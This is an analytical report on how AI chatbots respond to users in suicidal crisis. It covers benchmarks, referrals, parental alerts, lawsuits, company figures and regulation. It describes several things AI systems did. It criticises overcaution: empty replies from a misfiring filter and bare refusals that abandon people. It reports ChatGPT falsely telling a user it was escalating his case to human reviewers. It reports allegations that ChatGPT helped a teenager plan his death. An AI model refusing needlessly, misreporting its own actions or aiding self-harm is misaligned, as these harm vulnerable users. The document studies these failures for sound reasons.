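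| Calm the situation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Include a safety disclaimer | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The models did best on the items that require restraint and worst on those that require action. The disclaimer row matters less because the drafting template put a disclaimer on every list. Models missed at least one of the clinicians' resource steps in 35.3% of the conversations where they fully recognised the crisis. The rate ranged from 15.9% for the best model to 69.6% for the worst.

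Most of the failures were incomplete or generic guidance, which is a real fault but a much smaller one than TIME's summary suggests. In a sample of 200 failures, 94.5% of the conversations offered some route to human help, and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. Applied to the 35.3%, the sample implies that about 2% of the recognised crises got no route to human help anywhere in the conversation, and about 6% got none in the final reply.

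The scoring is also strict in a way that may not suit users, because it covers only the last reply. In 21% of the sampled failures from longer conversations, an earlier reply had offered a route to help, and someone who got a helpline number two messages ago may not want it again. Longer replies also scored higher. The top model's typical reply was 747 words long, which few people in a crisis will read, compared with 320 for the typical model in the test. A rough adjustment for length moved the top model from first place to seventh.

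To find out why the models leave things out, Rein and colleagues also showed 22 models pairs of replies, one of which met a criterion that the model's own reply had missed. For 85% of the missing material, weighted by importance, the model picked the better reply only when told the criterion. Of the written justifications about resources, 39.4% explicitly defended the omission. Some of those defences may be right, since some users find it patronising to be given a crisis line. More computing alone is unlikely to fix an omission that the model prefers.

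The worst substitute for an answer in the study was an empty reply, which one model returned in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because of a misdirected safety filter. It did this in 34.2% of the conversations where the user was becoming more agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. A test that rewarded refusal would have counted every empty reply as a success.

Referral was also a weak point a year earlier. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* describes a study by the paediatrician Ryan Brewster and colleagues, published in JAMA Network Open in October 2025. They posed as three teenagers who needed help with self-harm, sexual assault or drug use, in 75 conversations with 25 popular chatbots. General-purpose chatbots failed to refer the teenager to an appropriate resource, such as a helpline, in about 25% of conversations,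 and companion chatbots did worse. Brewster cautioned that the study did not compare the chatbots' answers with clinicians' answers.

Common Sense Media found a similar rate in ChatGPT's new teen mode, which missed more than a quarter of the referrals that three psychiatrists had judged necessary in advance. The two studies used different messages and scoring, so they don't show whether referral improved over the year. In another test, cited in *What AI Chatbots Get Wrong in a Crisis* (Moen, 2026), a consumer health chatbot displayed its crisis banner in only 4 of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts.

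A referral can also send people to the wrong country. Pichowicz and colleagues at Wroclaw Medical University in Poland reported in 2025 that many of the 29 mental health chatbots they tested gave American phone numbers, and that telling the chatbots the user's location only partly solved the problem. Moen notes that none of the 29 met the full standard for responding to a crisis. In December 2025 a journalist for The Verge in London asked several chatbots for a suicide helpline. ChatGPT and Gemini gave suitable local services, but others offered American ones or suggested that the user look for a number. DistressBench can't detect referrals to the wrong country, because its criteria assume that the user is in the United States.

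This should be one of the easiest failures to fix. A deployer can keep a checked list of services for each country and insert the right one automatically, which is safer than relying on phone numbers the model learned in training. If the user's location is uncertain, the chatbot can ask.

### Whether people call, and whether calling helps

A correct phone number helps only if the person uses it. In a trial published in 2019, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock tested a way to make this more likely on the peer-support platform Koko. Users whose messages suggested a crisis got a list of services. A randomly chosen group also went through a short automated exchange about what might stop them from contacting one, with a response to each concern. That group was 23% more likely to report using a service. If 30% of people would otherwise have done so, the exchange would raise this to about 37%. The result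 relies on self-reports, but it suggests that a referral should address people's reasons for not calling.

Fear of the police is one reason people avoid crisis lines. The organisations that run the 988 line say that fewer than 2% of contacts lead to an emergency dispatch. A chatbot could tell a frightened user this, but it should not promise that nobody will come.

The evidence that crisis lines help is encouraging but weak. In a 2007 study, Gould and colleagues assessed 1,085 suicidal callers to eight American centres. Callers' intent to die fell during the call. Among the 380 interviewed again some weeks later, hopelessness and psychological pain had fallen further, and about 12% said the call had kept them from harming or killing themselves. But the study had no comparison group, and people tend to call at their worst moment, so many would have felt somewhat better anyway. The two-thirds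 who were not interviewed again may also have fared worse than those who were.

Crisis lines also have limited capacity. The 988 line received more than 16 million calls, texts and chats in its first three years, or a little over 100,000 a week. If one in ten of the 1.2 million people a week who showed explicit suicidal signs on ChatGPT contacted a helpline, that would be 120,000 more contacts a week. These would be spread over many countries, but many of those have smaller services that depend on volunteers. If a chatbot turns someone away and the helpline then doesn't answer, that person has been rejected twice. Companies that send large numbers of people to crisis lines have a good reason to help pay for them.

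### Trusted contacts and parental alerts

With escalation, the system gets in touch with someone so that the distressed person doesn't have to. In 2026 OpenAI added a feature that lets ChatGPT users name someone they trust, whom the chatbot can contact if they are in distress. Because the user picks the person in advance, this is much less intrusive than alerting a stranger. But Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, reported that setting it up may be difficult for someone already in crisis. Sophie Rottenberg, who confided only in ChatGPT, might not have named anyone. A chatbot could suggest the feature when a user first mentions feeling low, which would reach more people than a settings page.

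OpenAI sends alerts to parents whose accounts are linked to their teenager's. Common Sense Media tested these alerts after ChatGPT for Teens launched in August 2026. Testers created more than a dozen accounts, linked each to a parent account and posed as four teenagers who were suicidal, injuring themselves or seriously ill with an eating disorder. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and the testers made explicit disclosures from the first few messages. No parent account received an alert.

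The organisation's wider testing did produce four alerts. Before the launch, one account sent 541 messages that psychiatrists thought warranted crisis resources. It triggered two alerts, one three hours after the first such message and the other three days after. A different account sent 251 such messages after the launch and triggered two alerts, each within an hour of testing on that topic. Neither of the later alerts gave the time of the conversation or was repeated as the disclosures continued.

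OpenAI objected that alerts start to work about three hours after accounts are linked, and that the testers hadn't waited long enough. Common Sense Media replied that some of the accounts had been linked for longer and still produced no alerts. The objection weakens the test, because only those longer-linked accounts count. If there were six of them, for instance, the absence of alerts would be compatible with a system that detects up to 39% of conversations with explicit disclosures, which would still be a poor rate.

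Common Sense Media concluded that alerts depend more on weeks of sensitive conversations than on the severity of any one message. That is plausible, but the accounts that triggered alerts had also been linked for longer and had many more chances to trigger one. Two alerts from 251 messages is a rate of 0.8% per message. If every message had that same chance, regardless of the account's history, a conversation with 30 disclosures would trigger an alert only about a fifth of the time. Either way, parents can't assume that all is well because they got no alert.

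In Common Sense Media's tests of AI mental health apps made for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a more direct response, a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. These apps have far fewer users than ChatGPT, which makes it easier to have people on hand. ChatGPT's alerts reach only families who have linked their accounts. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* points out that parental controls don't help most families, because people don't understand or adopt them.

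### Human reviewers

A company can also have its own staff read worrying conversations. The Pulitzer Center report describes an overstretched team at OpenAI with millions of messages to go through. One worker, Sarah, used to feel that the job was like reading people's diaries. According to the report's title, the reading often came too late to help. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that the company's investigators had earlier looked for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress.

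Reviewing everything in time would take a large workforce. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each conversation and reads for 30 hours a week can cover 360 conversations a week. Reading one from each of 1.2 million people in that time would take about 3,300 reviewers. At the error rates of the illustrative detector described earlier, false alarms would raise this to about 25,000. Reviewers would also need to be able to act on what they read. In 2025 OpenAI said that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. A reviewer who can neither write to the user nor contact anyone else can help improve the next version of the system but can't help the user during the crisis.

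Some users have believed that a human was on the way when nobody was. Fortune (2025) describes Allan Brooks, who had no history of mental illness and spent about three weeks in a paranoid spiral while talking to ChatGPT. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied the full conversations. Winsome Marketing recounts that ChatGPT repeatedly and falsely told Brooks that it was escalating the conversation for review by OpenAI and that humans would treat it as a serious incident. Such a claim may be worse than offering no escalation, because a person who thinks help is coming has less reason to look for it. A chatbot should mention an alert only when the software has sent one.

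### What alerts do to trust

Every form of escalation reveals what the user wrote to someone else, which is dangerous for some users. One of the teenagers in Common Sense Media's test, a 14-year-old, lives with an abusive father and tells ChatGPT that he would kill her if it contacted him. The test counts the missing alert to her parent as a failure. But alerting her father could have put her in more danger, and a child-protection service or another adult would have been a better choice. A system that alerts whoever holds the linked account can't choose a safer contact.

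People also disclose less when they fear the consequences. In a 2020 study by Blanchard and Farber, 66 therapy clients explained why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists, and fear of being taken to hospital was prominent among their reasons. Alerts could deter people even more from confiding in a chatbot if they chose it to avoid such consequences, though nobody seems to have measured this.

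Whether alerts are worthwhile depends on how many people they help and how many they discourage from confiding in the chatbot. Suppose that talking to a chatbot without alerts helps 5 of every 100 people at risk, and that alerts would help another 10 if everyone kept confiding in it. Alerts then do more good than harm unless over two-thirds of people stop confiding. If alerts are late or reach the wrong person, and help only 1 more in 100, they do net harm once more than one person in six stops.

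False alarms make people go quiet sooner, because users who experience them tell others. Schools that monitor pupils' accounts already get many false alarms. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that officials in Lawrence, Kansas, had judged nearly two-thirds of about 1,200 alerts from their monitoring software to be non-issues. A deployer can limit the damage by explaining in advance what triggers an alert and who receives it, and by asking the user about suicide before contacting anyone. It could also show the user the alert, unless doing so would be dangerous. It could leave the conversation out of the alert, because a parent who is told that a child may be at risk tonight seldom needs the transcript to act.

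### Two replies to one message

Suppose someone writes to a language model at one in the morning. They lost their job in the spring and have stopped seeing friends. They think their sister would be better off without them, and they want help writing her a letter so she will know it wasn't her fault.

A bare refusal might read: "I'm sorry, I can't help with that. Please contact a mental health professional." The model avoids writing the letter, but the person can still write it alone. Most professionals' offices are closed at that hour, and the reply includes no phone number or questions.

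Here is a reply that declines the same request and continues the conversation:

> I don't want to help with that letter, because it sounds like a goodbye, but I do want to keep talking with you. Are you thinking about killing yourself tonight? If you think you might act on it, please call emergency services now, or go to someone nearby so that you aren't alone. In the US, you can call or text 988 at any hour, even if you aren't sure it's serious enough. If you're somewhere else, tell me the country and I'll find the right number. You clearly care about your sister. Would it be safe to let her know how bad tonight is? I can help you write a message as simple as "I'm having a terrible night. Can you call me?"

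The second reply leaves out as much as the first. But it includes the question that the rest of the conversation depends on, a phone number, and a response to one common reason people don't call. It also uses the person's wish to write to their sister as a way to put them in touch with her. At about 130 words, it is short enough for someone in distress to read.

If the person says yes, the model should next help them get away from anything they could use to hurt themselves and stay in the conversation while they make the call. If they say they are a novelist working on a scene, the question has taken only a few seconds of their time. If the sister is the wrong person to tell, they can name somebody else.

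## How companies, courts and regulators set the balance

For most people in danger, a chatbot that asks about suicide and continues the conversation is better than one that only refuses, but it exposes the company to more legal risk. Each further message is another chance to make a mistake that the log will record. When companies decide how their chatbots reply, they weigh their own losses as well as the user's.

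### Who pays for each mistake

A company bears some of the loss from a harmful reply through lawsuits, bad press and investigations. It bears very little of the loss from a refusal, which falls on the user and perhaps on friends, crisis lines and emergency departments.

Suppose that a stricter refusal rule prevents ten deaths a year and contributes to twenty others. The rule would still look like a success to the company. Each of the ten prevented deaths might have left months of conversation for a lawyer to read. In the other twenty cases, the lawyer would find only a polite refusal, and relatives would find it very hard to show that a better answer would have changed anything.

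Lawsuits are expensive even for a company that wins. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, points out that defendants may have to hand over internal tests and risk assessments long before a trial. They may also settle cases they would probably win, because a jury's award is unpredictable.

Ateev Mehrotra, a physician at Brown University and a co-author of the RAND study of suicide questions, warned in the Associated Press story in The Standard that risk-averse lawyers could set the rule "Anything with the word suicide, don't answer the question". He said the researchers did not want this. A doctor who thinks a patient is at high risk has a duty to intervene, but chatbots have no such duty. Mehrotra complained that they mostly give the person a phone number and leave them to deal with the problem.

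In *Mental Health Tech Expert Says AI Can Help People*, the psychiatrist John Torous described much the same habit to Hepburn and expected it to change once companies were willing to take on more risk. A billing rule can also cut off a person in crisis as completely as a safety rule can. When Hepburn wrote to an old Claude model as a suicidal user, the reply was that the account had reached its message limit.

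Revenue gives companies a reason to keep answering, since a user who feels rebuffed may leave for a competitor. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* describes a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 that listed "interactions with real people" among ChatGPT's competitors. Companies don't profit from every extra hour of use, because a subscriber on a flat monthly fee costs more to serve the more they talk. But a subscription business needs people to keep coming back, and emotional attachment helps with that. Advertising rewards time more directly. When OpenAI announced adverts for ChatGPT in January 2026, it said it would keep them away from conversations about mental health, though it could still earn advertising income from the habitual use that comes before a crisis.

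Revenue and fear of liability mostly influence different conversations. In everyday conversations, companies profit from a warm chatbot because warmth brings people back, and nobody is likely to sue. When a user mentions suicide, companies are guided more by fear of liability. A company that followed both incentives would build a chatbot that is an affectionate companion for months and then switches to a stock phrase when the user mentions suicide. In the interviews by Tang and colleagues, this pattern hurt users most.

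### What the families allege

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In August, his parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). They allege that ChatGPT helped their son plan his death and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI had the technology to block such conversations, since it blocks requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to use it.

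In an amended complaint that October, the parents accused OpenAI of weakening its rules on self-harm. They say the 2022 rules required ChatGPT to decline to discuss the subject, while the 2024 rules required it not to change the subject or end the conversation. They say OpenAI made the change to increase engagement. But the clinical evidence on talking about suicide is also a good reason for the change, so the later rule could have been right even if the replies it led to were terrible.

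OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. In its answer to the complaint, the company argued that he had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, that he got around its safeguards in breach of the terms of use, and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Those referrals don't rebut the parents' main allegations, because a chatbot can repeatedly refer someone to help and still do harm in its other responses. No court has decided which account is right.

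The case is now part of a much larger proceeding. A San Francisco judge coordinated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI at the end of January 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), though National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports 12. Coordination puts one judge in charge of shared evidence and legal questions but does not determine who is at fault. By December there were 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

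One of these, filed in October, concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death in discussions of Stoic philosophy, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when Mathias expressed suicidal thoughts. If courts came to expect companies to end such conversations, many people would be cut off when they most need to talk. Alerting emergency services is easier to defend but has its own problems, and OpenAI may have had no service to call in the country where Mathias was.

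Other families are suing over what companies failed to do. Michigan Public (2026) reports on seven suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The families claim that OpenAI was negligent because it had flagged the shooter's account for violent planning and did not tell the authorities. These suits concern violence against others, but they suggest that a company risks liability for inaction when it already knew of the danger. That gives companies a reason not to look for danger, since a company that finds it and does nothing has more to explain in court than one that never looked.

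Ordinary medical advice has also led to a lawsuit. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that was keeping her alive, and that this amounted to practising medicine without a licence. The complaint gives companies a good reason to refuse every question about stopping a drug, even those where the right answer is to call the prescriber before changing anything.

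### What the courts have decided

The main legal question in the San Francisco cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. A company can be strictly liable for a defective product, even if it took reasonable care. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, so the families would have to prove carelessness.

The best-known ruling on this point came in a lawsuit that a Florida mother brought against Character Technologies, the maker of the companion app Character.AI, and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* explains that the court had to decide in May 2025 whether her product claims could proceed, since ideas and expressions do not usually count as products. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the court allowed claims based on defects in the app itself, but not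 claims based on ideas or expressions within it. A missing age check would count as a defect in the app, while the wording of a single reply might count as expression. The court assumed that the mother's allegations were true, as courts do at that stage, and no jury tested them because the companies agreed to settle in January 2026.

California's law on defective designs may give more weight to the harm of refusing to answer than companies' lawyers seem to assume. Under one of its two tests, which the state's Supreme Court set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* in 1978, a jury weighs the danger of a design against its benefits. The factors include how likely and how grave the harm is, whether a safer design was feasible, and what disadvantages that design would have had for consumers. This is close to comparing p × H with A. A company could argue that a chatbot that ended the conversation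 with every suicidal user would have harmed more people than it saved, but it would have to collect data on what happens to people after a refusal. Under the other test, the jury considers only whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, which makes this argument harder to use.

Federal judge Richard Seeborg has also let a wrongful-death suit against OpenAI go ahead without waiting for the state cases. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, he reasoned that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the risks a company knew about, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others. The ruling is procedural and does not decide whether OpenAI is liable.

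Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026 (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). In September a federal judge returned the case to state court, deciding only which court should hear it (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Uthmeier then asked for an order that would bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Barring minors would be the broadest form of refusal. It would protect teenagers from the failures that Common Sense Media found, but would also take the chatbot away from those who have confided in nobody else.

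In October eight more states sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states also cite flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to build dependence. Like the families' suits, this allegation makes it legally riskier to design a chatbot to be hard to stop using, while the main charge makes it riskier to advertise a chatbot as safe. That could make companies more reluctant to publish test results, since plaintiffs might later call any reassuring figure a false promise.

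### What the companies publish

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures. In October 2025, it reported that an updated GPT-5 followed the company's own guides to good and bad replies in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the version released in August. Software graded the replies in more than 1,000 conversations, which OpenAI chose because they were likely to provoke bad replies. The 9% failure rate therefore doesn't apply to ordinary use, for which OpenAI has not published a rate. The test also doesn't show whether the replies helped anyone.

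The post also includes an estimate of how much less often noncompliant replies occurred in real traffic after the update. Clinicians also compared the new model's replies with those from GPT-4o, an older model.

| Subject | Compliance on hard cases | Cut in failures this implies | Cut in real traffic | Cut in undesired replies, judged by clinicians against GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
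| Suicide and self-harm | 77% to 91% | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Psychosis and mania | 27% to 92% | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 97% | 94% | 80% | 42% |

The three measures roughly agree for suicide, but for psychosis and emotional reliance the software's grades showed a far bigger improvement than the clinicians' did. Part of the gap may come from the different baselines, because GPT-4o could have been better than the August version of GPT-5 on these cases. But OpenAI used the same guides to train the model and to grade it, so the model may also have learned to satisfy the guides in ways that clinicians don't value. The clinicians' figures are probably the better estimate of how much the replies improved.

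Later figures are harder to compare because the tests differ. OpenAI's December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2 gives self-harm scores of 0.938 for the fast version and 0.963 for the reasoning version. In 2026 the company reported the 39% improvement for GPT-5.5 Instant but gave no starting rate. None of these figures measures how often the model withheld help it should have given.

In *Protecting the well-being of our users*, a December 2025 post, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk and refused 0.075% of harmless ones. The rate of appropriate responses was 86% in longer simulated conversations and 70% when the model had to take over real conversations partway through, many of which an older model had already handled badly. Publishing only the first figure would give a very flattering picture. The refusal figure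 covers only single requests and does not count needless banners or sudden changes of tone.

Anthropic's constitution, its written principles for Claude, treats an unhelpful reply as having downsides of its own. It also requires Claude to point users to emergency services when a life is at risk, whatever the deployer's instructions. Under OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, the model should support users' relationships with other people, avoid affirming beliefs not grounded in reality, and watch for indirect signs of suicidal thinking. Both documents favour engaging with the person over a flat refusal.

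Google publishes less on this subject. Its policy guidelines for Gemini prohibit instructions for suicide and self-harm. The model card for Gemini 3 Pro lists changes in safety violations and unjustified refusals relative to an earlier model, but has no separate figures for the topic of suicide. In August 2026 a Google director told Axios that Gemini "continues to improve". Outsiders can check that claim only by running their own tests.

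### A shared test

Figures would be easier to compare if every company used the same test. In *VERA-MH*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) offer a free three-step test for conversations with people who may be suicidal. Most of them work for Spring Health, a mental health care company.

First, a language model simulates 100 users. Clinicians set the mix of risk, with 30 users at high risk, 30 at medium, 30 at low and 10 at no risk. The users also differ in age, isolation, access to care and how readily they disclose suicidal thoughts. Each has two conversations of up to 30 turns with the chatbot.

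Then a second model judges each conversation on whether the chatbot noticed possible risk, asked about it, guided the person to human care, was supportive, and was honest about the limits of AI. The judge answers up to 35 narrow questions, most of them yes or no, starting with the most serious faults. If it finds a fault, it records a rating for that dimension and moves on to the next. Finally, software counts how often each dimension was rated best practice, suboptimal or potentially very harmful.

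This structure seems to make judgements more consistent. Clinicians' agreement with one another, corrected for chance, was 0.77, and the judge model agreed with clinicians at least as well. Different judge models agreed with one another at 0.78. The clinicians had practised with the rubric, so their agreement shows that trained people can apply the rules consistently, but it doesn't show that the rules reduce deaths.

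Belli and colleagues designed VERA-MH to test whether a chatbot is safe, not whether it helps, so a chatbot with a perfect score might still not make its users any less depressed. The scoring also covers only the text of the replies, so a banner, an alert to a parent or a handover to a human adds nothing to the score.

The most important gap for the question of when to hold back is that chatbots aren't scored on the ten simulated users who are not at risk. When the judge finds no suicide risk in a conversation, it marks every dimension as not relevant, so a chatbot could send all ten to a crisis line over a bad day at work and lose no points. A bare refusal would at least score badly with the other 90, because the rubric calls for questions and support. Two easy improvements would be to score the ten as well and to count how often simulated users leave. Belli and colleagues let them leave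 when the conversation seemed useless to them, and many did so in apparent frustration. Their patience is invented, but the count could still show which chatbots are the most frustrating.

### Services that shut down

Sometimes a deployer withdraws the whole service. The US National Eating Disorders Association took down its chatbot Tessa in May 2023, after users reported that it recommended calorie counting and weight loss. Researchers had built Tessa from responses that people had approved, and a trial had found that it reduced concerns about weight and shape. The association said the company running the software had added generative features without its knowledge.

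Taking Tessa down was clearly right, because diet advice is among the worst things to give someone with an eating disorder. But the association had already announced that it was closing its human helpline, which had served tens of thousands of people a year. The harm of withdrawing the chatbot was high because people who came for help then found neither a chatbot nor a helpline.

Woebot's app, which about 1.5 million people had used, closed in June 2025 for a different reason. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news site STAT that the main cause was the cost and difficulty of meeting the requirements of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had not yet worked out how to regulate language models. Woebot's replies were scripted, so it could not make up a message encouraging someone to die. Its closure left those users with general-purpose chatbots, which had not had to meet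 the FDA's requirements because their makers did not present them as treatment.

Joe Braidwood closed a third service, a therapy app called Yara AI, later that year. He told *Fortune* that AI could be useful for people with everyday stress but was dangerous for people in crisis, and that Yara could not reliably separate the two groups. Closing is a defensible choice for a small company that can't solve this sorting problem. Larger companies have the same problem but can spend more money on solving it.

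### What each law makes costlier

Laws now add their own costs, and they penalise quite different things.

| Rule | Main requirement | Conduct it makes costlier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois therapy law, August 2025 | Only licensed professionals may provide or offer therapy | Selling a chatbot as a therapist |
| New York companion law, November 2025 | Detect signs of suicidal thinking and refer the user to crisis services | Missing a warning sign, or passing for human |
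| California's SB 243, January 2026 | Keep and publish a protocol for suicide and self-harm | Having no protocol, or failing to refer |
| FDA device rules | Get authorisation for software meant to treat a disorder | Claiming to treat depression |
| EU AI Act | Do not exploit vulnerable people in ways that cause significant harm | Manipulative design |
| UK device and online safety rules | Meet device rules if the purpose is medical, and tackle illegal content on covered services | Medical claims, and content that encourages suicide |

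Illinois comes closest to a ban. Its law lets licensed therapists use AI for paperwork and similar support, but AI may not make therapeutic decisions or communicate with clients as a therapist would. A violation can cost up to $10,000. The law exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy, so whether it applies depends largely on how a company describes its product. People in Illinois can still talk to ChatGPT about their depression. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that the app Earkick had stopped describing its chatbot as a therapist, and that Ash was blocking users in Illinois.

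The law's main weakness is that it raises costs most for companies that say they offer mental health support, which are also the most likely to employ clinicians. Companies that offer a general-purpose chatbot with a disclaimer face much less risk. The law does protect people from paying for a "therapist" with no training or licence.

California's SB 243 applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, a definition that may cover ChatGPT. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content about suicidal thinking, suicide or self-harm, and for referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. Every three hours, they must remind users they know are minors to take a break. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

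The easiest way to comply may be to refuse and give a phone number. This produces no content about suicide and adds one to the count of referrals, but the count doesn't show whether the person called. A better report would also include how many people left the conversation after the referral and how many of the flags were false.

New York's law has a similar duty to refer. It covers systems designed to simulate a human relationship by remembering past conversations and asking personal questions, and it requires their operators to remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a person. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Both laws make it harder for a company to protect itself by never looking for signs that users are in danger, which is probably their most useful effect.

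The FDA regulates software by its intended use. A company that says its chatbot treats depression needs evidence that it works, while one that promises general wellness can usually avoid FDA review. In November 2025 the FDA's digital health advisers discussed generative devices for mental health, including a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe for depression. The FDA had not authorised any such device by then, and the committee's advice does not bind it. Unlike most of these rules, the FDA's approach weighs the benefits of good answers against the risks. But Woebot's closure suggests that few companies may be able to afford the review.

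The EU's AI Act bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social situation in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban could cover a companion app designed to stop lonely people from leaving, but it would be hard to apply to a chatbot that gives a bad answer. Software meant to treat a disorder must also meet the EU's medical device rules. In Britain, the medicines regulator published guidance in 2025 on when mental health software counts as a medical device. The Online Safety Act was written for social media and search, and did not cover some one-to-one chatbots. The government said in February 2026 that it would close this gap.

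None of these rules penalizes needless refusal. A doctor who stops treating a patient in danger can face a claim for abandonment, but a company whose chatbot stops helping a user in danger has usually complied if the chatbot displays a hotline number. Regulators could discourage needless refusal without forcing chatbots to answer everything by requiring companies to publish how often their chatbots turn away people whom clinicians think they should have helped.

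### Three policies

Illinois keeps language models out of therapy. Supporters of this policy have a good argument about accountability. A therapist has training, a licence to lose and the power to act when a client is in danger. A therapist's blind spot affects dozens of clients, while a fault in a popular model affects everyone who uses it. Nobody has measured H well, so it is reasonable to want proof of safety before a product reaches the public. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a related proposal in 2024 for federal testing before release, as for a new drug or aircraft.

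Others want chatbots to engage fully, with safeguards in the background. OpenAI leaned this way in an October 2025 post that described ChatGPT as a potentially "supportive space" for people to work through their feelings. Alex Cardinell, the founder of the companion app Nomi, went further in a 2024 interview that Hepburn describes. Cardinell wanted the companion to stay in character even when a user talked about self-harm, and to decide for itself what would help. The interviewer, Casey Newton, called this "kind of absurd". Cardinell had a point that "corporate-speak" can hurt users, and people who have nobody else lose the most from being turned away. But staying in character also deepens users' dependence on the companion, and it leaves the most serious decisions to a model whose errors may be hard to detect.

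The third policy is to answer questions according to their level of risk. The RAND researchers support something like it. They want chatbots to answer basic questions about suicide, withhold instructions, and meet published safety benchmarks. Their lead author, Ryan McBain, does not demand that chatbots be perfect before release.

The earlier example of 1,000 requests allows a rough comparison of the three. With H = 100 and A = 20, answering nothing has a total loss of 20,000, answering everything has a loss of 9,700, and withholding only the riskiest 100 answers has a loss of 6,700. This advantage depends on identifying the riskiest answers. If the system withheld 100 answers at random, the loss would be 10,730, worse than answering everything. Answering nothing would be the best policy only if A were below 0.5, because the safest 400 answers have an error rate of only 0.5%.

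Supporters of a ban could reply that A really is that low, or even negative, because people who can't use a chatbot will find a human. That is true for some people, but a ban on AI therapy leaves general-purpose chatbots available, so many of the people it turns away will use those instead. The numbers in the example are also invented, and a ban would look much better if the model were wrong in half of all cases.

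Risk tiers also have a practical problem. In one question that RAND's clinicians rated medium-risk, a person says they are having suicidal thoughts and asks for advice. A company that refused everything above low risk would turn that person away. The rating works better as a guide to what the reply should leave out. Replies at every tier should leave out instructions for self-harm, but a reply to this person should ask whether they are safe tonight, give a crisis line number that works in their country, and answer their request for advice.
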